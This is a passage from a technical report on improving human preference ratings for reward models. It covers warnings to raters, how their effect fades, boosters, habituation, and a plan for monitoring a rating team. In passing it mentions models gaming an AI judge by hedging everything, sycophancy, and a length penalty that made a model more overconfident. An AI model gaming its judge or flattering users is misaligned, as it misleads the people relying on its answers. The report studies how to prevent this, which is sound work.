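Leng and colleagues trained reward models to favour high confidence on answers that had won a comparison and low confidence on those that had lost. With one language model, this reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. The method needs no answer key because it treats the winner as the better answer. If raters have chosen a persuasive wrong answer, it will teach the reward model to favour high confidence on that answer.

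A developer could also penalise hedging directly. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, sets a hedge limit based on each description's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each hedge over the limit. The penalty is meant to stop models from gaming the judge by hedging everything. It applies whether or not a hedge is justified, so it can reduce excessive hedging but cannot teach a model when to be unsure.

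### Mixing warned and unwarned judgements

A developer can offset a negative b by adding judgements from unwarned raters, but the opposing biases still add errors. Suppose everyone has an a of 1.5, and half the choices come from raters with a b of 1 and half from raters with a b of −1. The correct answer then wins 77% of both misleading and helpful pairs. A reward model fitted to these pairs would have a b of 0, as intended, but its a would be only 1.2, lower than that of any rater in the pool.

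*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that stress could shift raters' preferences, and that averaging many judgements removes random shifts but not a shift that most raters share. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, without an experiment to support it, but the point about averaging would apply equally to a warning that every rater reads. If only the raters on medical questions saw the warning, the reward model could learn to favour hedging in medicine and confidence elsewhere.

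General distrust can also return when raters approve or reject single answers. Warned raters would then give lower marks than unwarned raters to equally good answers. The developer should record which warning, if any, each rater saw before each judgement, and spread warned and unwarned raters evenly across subjects and models. It can then estimate the weights separately for each group before deciding whether to combine their data.

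### Checking the trained model

Even a reward model that passes these tests can have unexpected effects in training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection, or from a correction that shifts the bias to another feature. The trained model may write answers unlike any in the test set.

They demonstrated such a shift by penalising long answers while training a small language model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A warning that taught raters to mark down long answers could make a model more overconfident in the same way. This is also an inference, because the penalty changed the reward and not people's judgements.

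The decisive test of a warning would use two reward models, one trained on judgements from warned raters and the other on judgements from unwarned raters, with both groups judging the same answers to the same questions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes a similar design for a simple delivery game, in which researchers taught people a rule for giving preferences and then derived a reward function from their choices. A language model developer would train two copies of the same model, one with each reward model, and compare their answers to new questions.

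The comparison should cover accuracy, length and how often each copy hedges its correct and its wrong answers. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend tracking sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and repeating the test with a different starting model. Suppose the copy trained on warned judgements hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, while the other copy hedges 20% and 10%. The warning has then helped the model to signal its errors. If the copy trained on warned judgements instead hedges 40% of both and is no more accurate than the other, the warning has only made it hedge more, whether its answers are right or wrong.

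## How fast a warning fades and when to repeat it

A developer may collect raters' judgements for months, but a warning that improves those judgements on the first day may wear off by the second week. Researchers have measured this fading in news readers and social media users, though apparently not in raters.

### Five experiments over a month

The most detailed figures come from Maertens and colleagues, whose 2025 paper describes five experiments with 11,759 US adults. They tested some people straight after an inoculation and others up to a month later, and gave some a booster in between. The inoculation was a text in one experiment, the Bad News game in another, and a short video about emotionally manipulative language in the other three.

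In the text experiment, people estimated what share of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate (the correct answer is 97%). They then read a misleading petition and estimated again. Average estimates fell from 84% to 80% among people who had read nothing relevant beforehand. Among people who had just read an inoculation, which also stated the scientific consensus, estimates rose from 85% to 92%.

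Bad News players rated the reliability of misleading posts. Video viewers rated how manipulative posts were, and the researchers measured the gap between their ratings of manipulative posts and neutral versions of the same stories. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far inoculated people differed from a control group in the intended direction. The video figures come from the last of the three video experiments.

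| Inoculation | At once | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

None of these figures separates discrimination from response bias. The text experiment measured belief in a single fact, the game experiment covered only misleading posts, and the video experiments compared average ratings.

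In the text and game experiments, nearly half of the people due back after a month did not return, and 60% dropped out of the last video experiment. The control groups lost similar shares, so the comparisons are reasonably fair, but they cover only people who were willing to come back. The game experiment ended up with about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220. The 95% interval for its effect after nine days runs from −0.01 to 0.50, so the game may still have had an effect then.

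### The shape of the decline

A half-life is the time an effect takes to fall by half. If an effect falls from d₁ to d₂ over t days at a steady proportional rate, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(d₁/d₂)

The text effect fell from 0.739 to 0.384 in the first eight days, a half-life of about 8.5 days. It fell to 0.281 over the next 21 days, a half-life of about 47 days. No single half-life describes both periods. If the early rate had continued, only 0.07 would have remained after 29 days.

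A curve that drops steeply and then flattens fits better. For example, d(t) = 0.74 × (1 + t)^−0.3, with t in days, gives 0.38 after eight days and 0.27 after 29. Memory studies often find curves of this general shape. Maertens and colleagues likewise conclude that most of the loss comes early. Contrary to McGuire's suspicion, they found no sign that protection grows in the days after an inoculation. But the text experiment had no test before the eighth day, so it would have missed a brief rise.

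Three measurements are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The 95% intervals run from 0.21 to 0.56 after eight days and from 0.09 to 0.47 after 29, so the effect might have stopped falling after the first week or almost disappeared by the end of the month. Predictions further ahead are even less certain. After 90 days, the curve above gives 0.19, while a constant half-life of 47 days gives 0.11.

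The booster was a second reading of the same text after about eight days. After 29 days, the effect was larger in people who had read the text twice than in those who had read it once (0.48 against 0.28), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). If the second reading had only restarted the decline, the curve would predict an effect of about 0.29 after another 21 days. The observed effect of 0.48 suggests that a second reading does more than that, but 0.29 is at the very edge of the observed effect's 95% interval.

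The effect of a warning to raters will probably fade faster than the effect of the text did. The text taught one fact, which the petition disputed, so people only had to remember that fact. A rater has to remember a way of checking answers and apply it to new subjects, which is closer to what the game and the video taught.

### Why memory seems to matter more than motivation

Maertens and colleagues compared two explanations of why people resist misinformation. McGuire's idea was that threat motivates them to resist. A simpler explanation is that protection lasts as long as people remember the lesson. The researchers tested memory with 12 questions about the lesson and asked people how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, memory predicted resistance better than motivation did. Motivation seemed to help mainly by improving memory.

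The last video experiment compared three boosters, which people watched about nine days after the original 30-second video. One was a repeat of the original video. Another repeated the explanation of manipulative language but left out the emotional music and the warning. The third had the music and the warning but no explanation.

| Second video | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 0.23 |
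| Original video again | 0.25 |
| Warning without explanation | 0.26 |
| Explanation without warning | 0.44 |

The explanation did best. It beat the unrelated video by about three times the standard error implied by the published figures, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Reminding people of the danger added almost nothing. A reminder for raters should therefore repeat how to check an answer instead of repeating that some answers are wrong.

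The evidence that remembering the warning improves judgement still has gaps. People who pay more attention may both remember more and judge better, even if remembering doesn't cause the better judgement. The warning video did not make people feel more motivated, so the experiment could not test the effect of extra motivation. Watching the original video again improved memory slightly more than the explanation did (0.33 standard deviations against 0.27) but hardly improved people's judgements, so something other than the amount remembered must have made the explanation more effective.

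Another team, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, found evidence that memory also matters for a different treatment, correcting false claims. People usually accept a correction at first but drift back towards the false belief. In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2022), failing to remember the correction predicted this drift.

### Testing as a way to remember

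Everyone in the last video experiment judged a set of posts right after the first video, and this test may have prolonged the effect. In the earlier video experiments, which tested separate groups at each delay, the effect stopped being statistically significant within two weeks.

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 503 and 673 people, on how quickly the effect of training against misinformation fades. In the first, people watched an inoculation video, and only some of them were tested straight afterwards by judging social media posts. Two days later, the people who had been tested were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (by 0.42 standard deviations), while the rest were no better than the controls (0.01). The second experiment used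 a game instead of a video and had very similar results. It also indicated that the test works by strengthening memory of the lesson.

Regular testing may preserve an effect for much longer. In the experiments in *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), people played Bad News or Tetris and then rated news headlines. With regular tests, the effect of Bad News stayed stable for at least three months. In a second experiment without regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. *Interventions for combating COVID-19 misinformation*, a systematic review, also concludes that lasting effects depend on repetition and regular testing, but it relies heavily on the same experiments.

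A longer-lasting effect helps only if people are judging better. The immediate change in these experiments was mostly a shift towards distrust, so regular tests may have preserved that distrust for three months.

Raters may have an advantage over these participants because they start judging answers minutes after reading a warning, while a news reader may not think about an inoculation again for weeks. Judging those answers could serve as the immediate test, but only if raters use the check they have just read about, and many answers may not call for it. A developer can make sure raters use the check by having them judge a few practice answers before they start work.

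Capewell and colleagues also found no evidence that unrelated videos shown alongside an inoculation weakened it. A developer can probably include a warning in a longer training session, as long as raters apply the warning straight away.

### A lead that lasted five months

The Instagram study by van der Linden and colleagues seems to contradict these results. The treated group watched a 19-second video about emotional manipulation and got no booster, yet its lead was as large after five months as at the start.

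| When users answered | Treated users correct | Control users correct | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within about ten days | 59.6% | 38.2% | 21 points |
| Five months later | 66.4% | 44.0% | 22 points |

In the test, users saw one invented headline and chose whether it was an example of fearmongering or a false dilemma. Control users scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them may not have known what a false dilemma was. Part of the treated users' lead could therefore come from learning the term. The test also had no neutral headline, so it couldn't show whether treated users had started to see manipulation where there was none.

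Instagram does not let researchers assign users at random, so the researchers sensibly used birth months instead. But they then counted people as treated only if they had watched at least half of the video, and only about 12% of those it reached did. Control users did not have to show any such interest.

This selection could explain why the lead did not shrink. People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already know more about the subject, and they would still know more five months later. The follow-up had 432 responses from control users but only 244 from treated users, probably not the same people as in the first poll. Treated users who were more interested in the subject may also have been more likely to answer. The result is consistent with a lasting effect, but it is too weak to justify warning raters only once.

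### When people stop noticing a warning

Repeating a warning can also backfire, because people pay less attention each time they see it. Psychologists call this habituation, and the best evidence comes from computer security.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students who installed apps on their own phones. Before each installation, a notice listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos. Some students always saw the same notice design, while others saw one whose colours, symbols or animation kept changing.

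At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students who saw the changing design rejected 76%, while those who saw the fixed design rejected 55%. Each notice reduced the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing design. Some of the decline may have come from boredom, or from learning that nothing bad happened after installing a risky app. But both groups had the same task, so the difference between them must come from the design.

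The students saw about five notices a day, or roughly 70 over the whole experiment. A rater who judged 100 answers a day, each with a banner beside it, would see more than that on the first day.

Attention can fall even faster than behaviour changes. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review, describes a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 22 people while showing them the same images six times. Responses in several regions involved in vision and attention kept falling throughout. Some regions responded more strongly to security warnings than to ordinary software screens, but their responses fell at a similar rate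 for both. Raters may therefore stop paying attention to an important warning as quickly as they would to any other notice.

A break from warnings helps somewhat. In a separate experiment using brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. In the field experiment, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high after a break of at least a day, but that estimate is imprecise.

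Changing a banner's colour once a week would probably slow habituation, but it would not remind raters how to check an answer. A short question that makes them recall the method from memory does remind them, and it is harder to ignore. Capewell's participants practised by judging posts, so judging exercises have better evidence behind them than recall questions. A good booster could combine a judging exercise with a recall question.

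### When skill and distrust fade at different rates

A warning may both teach raters how to check an answer and make them warier, and these effects may fade at different rates. Raters could forget the method but still vaguely distrust the answers, or they could become less wary but keep checking out of habit. None of the experiments above tracked discrimination and response bias separately over time, so nobody knows which is more common.

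The next table uses invented figures to show what would happen in each case. The unwarned raters are those from the earlier worked example. Right after the warning, raters are better at judging answers (higher d′) and more reluctant to approve them (higher c).

| Raters | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Just after the warning | 78% | 22% | 1.56 | 0.00 |
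| A month later, both effects half gone | 82% | 35% | 1.30 | −0.26 |
| A month later, only distrust left | 70% | 30% | 1.04 | 0.00 |
| A month later, only skill left | 90% | 40% | 1.56 | −0.52 |

Raters who kept only their distrust approve 30% of wrong answers, while raters who kept all of their new skill approve 40%. A developer who tracked only wrong answers would wrongly conclude that the warning had lasted best in the first group.

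Raters who are still distrustful but have lost their skill at checking answers need practice, with confident correct answers among the examples. Another stern warning could make their ratings worse. Raters who can still check well but have lost their distrust may need nothing, unless approving a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a correct one.

If raters choose between two answers instead, the developer should track the weights from the previous section, a for correctness and b for confident wording. If the warning had lowered b from 1 to 0, a gradual rise back towards 1 would mean raters were starting to favour confident answers again.

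### An upkeep plan for a rating team

The developer first needs a baseline, so for two weeks before any warning, it would add about ten hidden test items a week to every rater's ordinary work, covering the four combinations of wording and correctness described earlier. It would then warn a randomly chosen half of the team and leave the other half unwarned for perhaps eight more weeks as a control group.

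Right after the warning, the warned raters should judge about five practice answers, some correct and some wrong, and see an explanation of each. The unwarned half should judge the same answers without explanations. The test items continue every week, without feedback, so that raters don't learn to recognise them.

The first booster could come about a week after the warning, because the text effect had lost nearly half its size by then. After that, one reasonable rule is for the developer to give another booster when the warned raters' lead in d′ over the unwarned raters has fallen to half its initial size.

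This rule will sometimes be triggered by chance. Suppose the warning raises d′ from 1.04 to 1.56, and each half of the team has 50 raters who judge five correct and five wrong test items a week. The weekly lead has a standard error of about 0.18, so it would appear to have halved in about 7% of weeks even if the warning's effect had not faded. Averaging two weeks cuts this to about 2%. These figures don't allow for real differences between raters and between items. A few false alarms are tolerable because an unnecessary booster takes only a few minutes.

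The rule doesn't work for small teams. With ten raters in each half, the standard error would be about 0.40, too large to show whether a lead of 0.52 had halved. A small team could instead schedule boosters after one week, one month and three months. These widening gaps follow from the shape of the text curve, but no experiment has tested them.

A booster might start by asking raters to recall the method: "What should you check first when an answer sounds certain?" After they reply, it would remind them to find the step that the conclusion depends on, and then give them a new example to judge:

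> A conference runs from 3 June to 10 June, including both dates. A model answers: "It lasts exactly seven days, because 10 − 3 = 7."

The subtraction leaves out the first day, so the conference lasts eight days. Raters should also see a correct answer in the same tone, such as "It lasts exactly eight days, because both 3 June and 10 June count." The exercise can be short. In one of the experiments by Maertens and colleagues, a 30-second version of a video worked about as well as one lasting nearly two minutes.

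The examples need replacing when the model starts to make different kinds of mistake, because raters who have learned to check arithmetic may still miss a citation that doesn't support its claim. A change of subject alone may not matter much. In *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, Lewandowsky and Yesilada (2021) showed some of their 591 UK participants a video that described three misleading techniques without mentioning Islam. These participants then found both Islamophobic and radical-Islamist videos less reliable than a control group did. But the researchers had written both target videos around the three techniques and tested people in the same session, so the result suggests only that a lesson can transfer to new subjects soon afterwards if the faults stay the same.

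Whenever the developer updates the model, experts should check a sample of its answers for new kinds of error. The test items need updating at the same time, because raters can keep scoring well on the old model's mistakes while approving the new model's wrong answers.

Comparing the two halves of the team helps the developer choose a response:

| Weekly test items show | Likely cause | Response |
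|---|---|---|
| d′ falls among warned raters only | The lesson is fading | Give a booster |
| d′ falls in both halves | Harder test items, or new kinds of error | Check the items and write new examples |
| d′ is steady, but warned raters approve fewer confident correct answers | Growing distrust of confident wording | Practise with confident correct answers |
| d′ is steady, and c returns to its starting value | Wariness is fading | Usually none |

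After the eight weeks, the developer can warn the second half of the team and compare its early results with the first half's. That leaves no unwarned group for comparison, so the developer should delay each later booster by two weeks for a random half of the raters. If the raters who get the booster first don't improve relative to those still waiting, the booster isn't working and needs a new design.

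The developer should also store the date of the rater's last warning or booster with each judgement. If the team turns out to have judged less accurately during a particular month, the developer can find the affected preference data and have raters judge those answers again before training a reward model on them.
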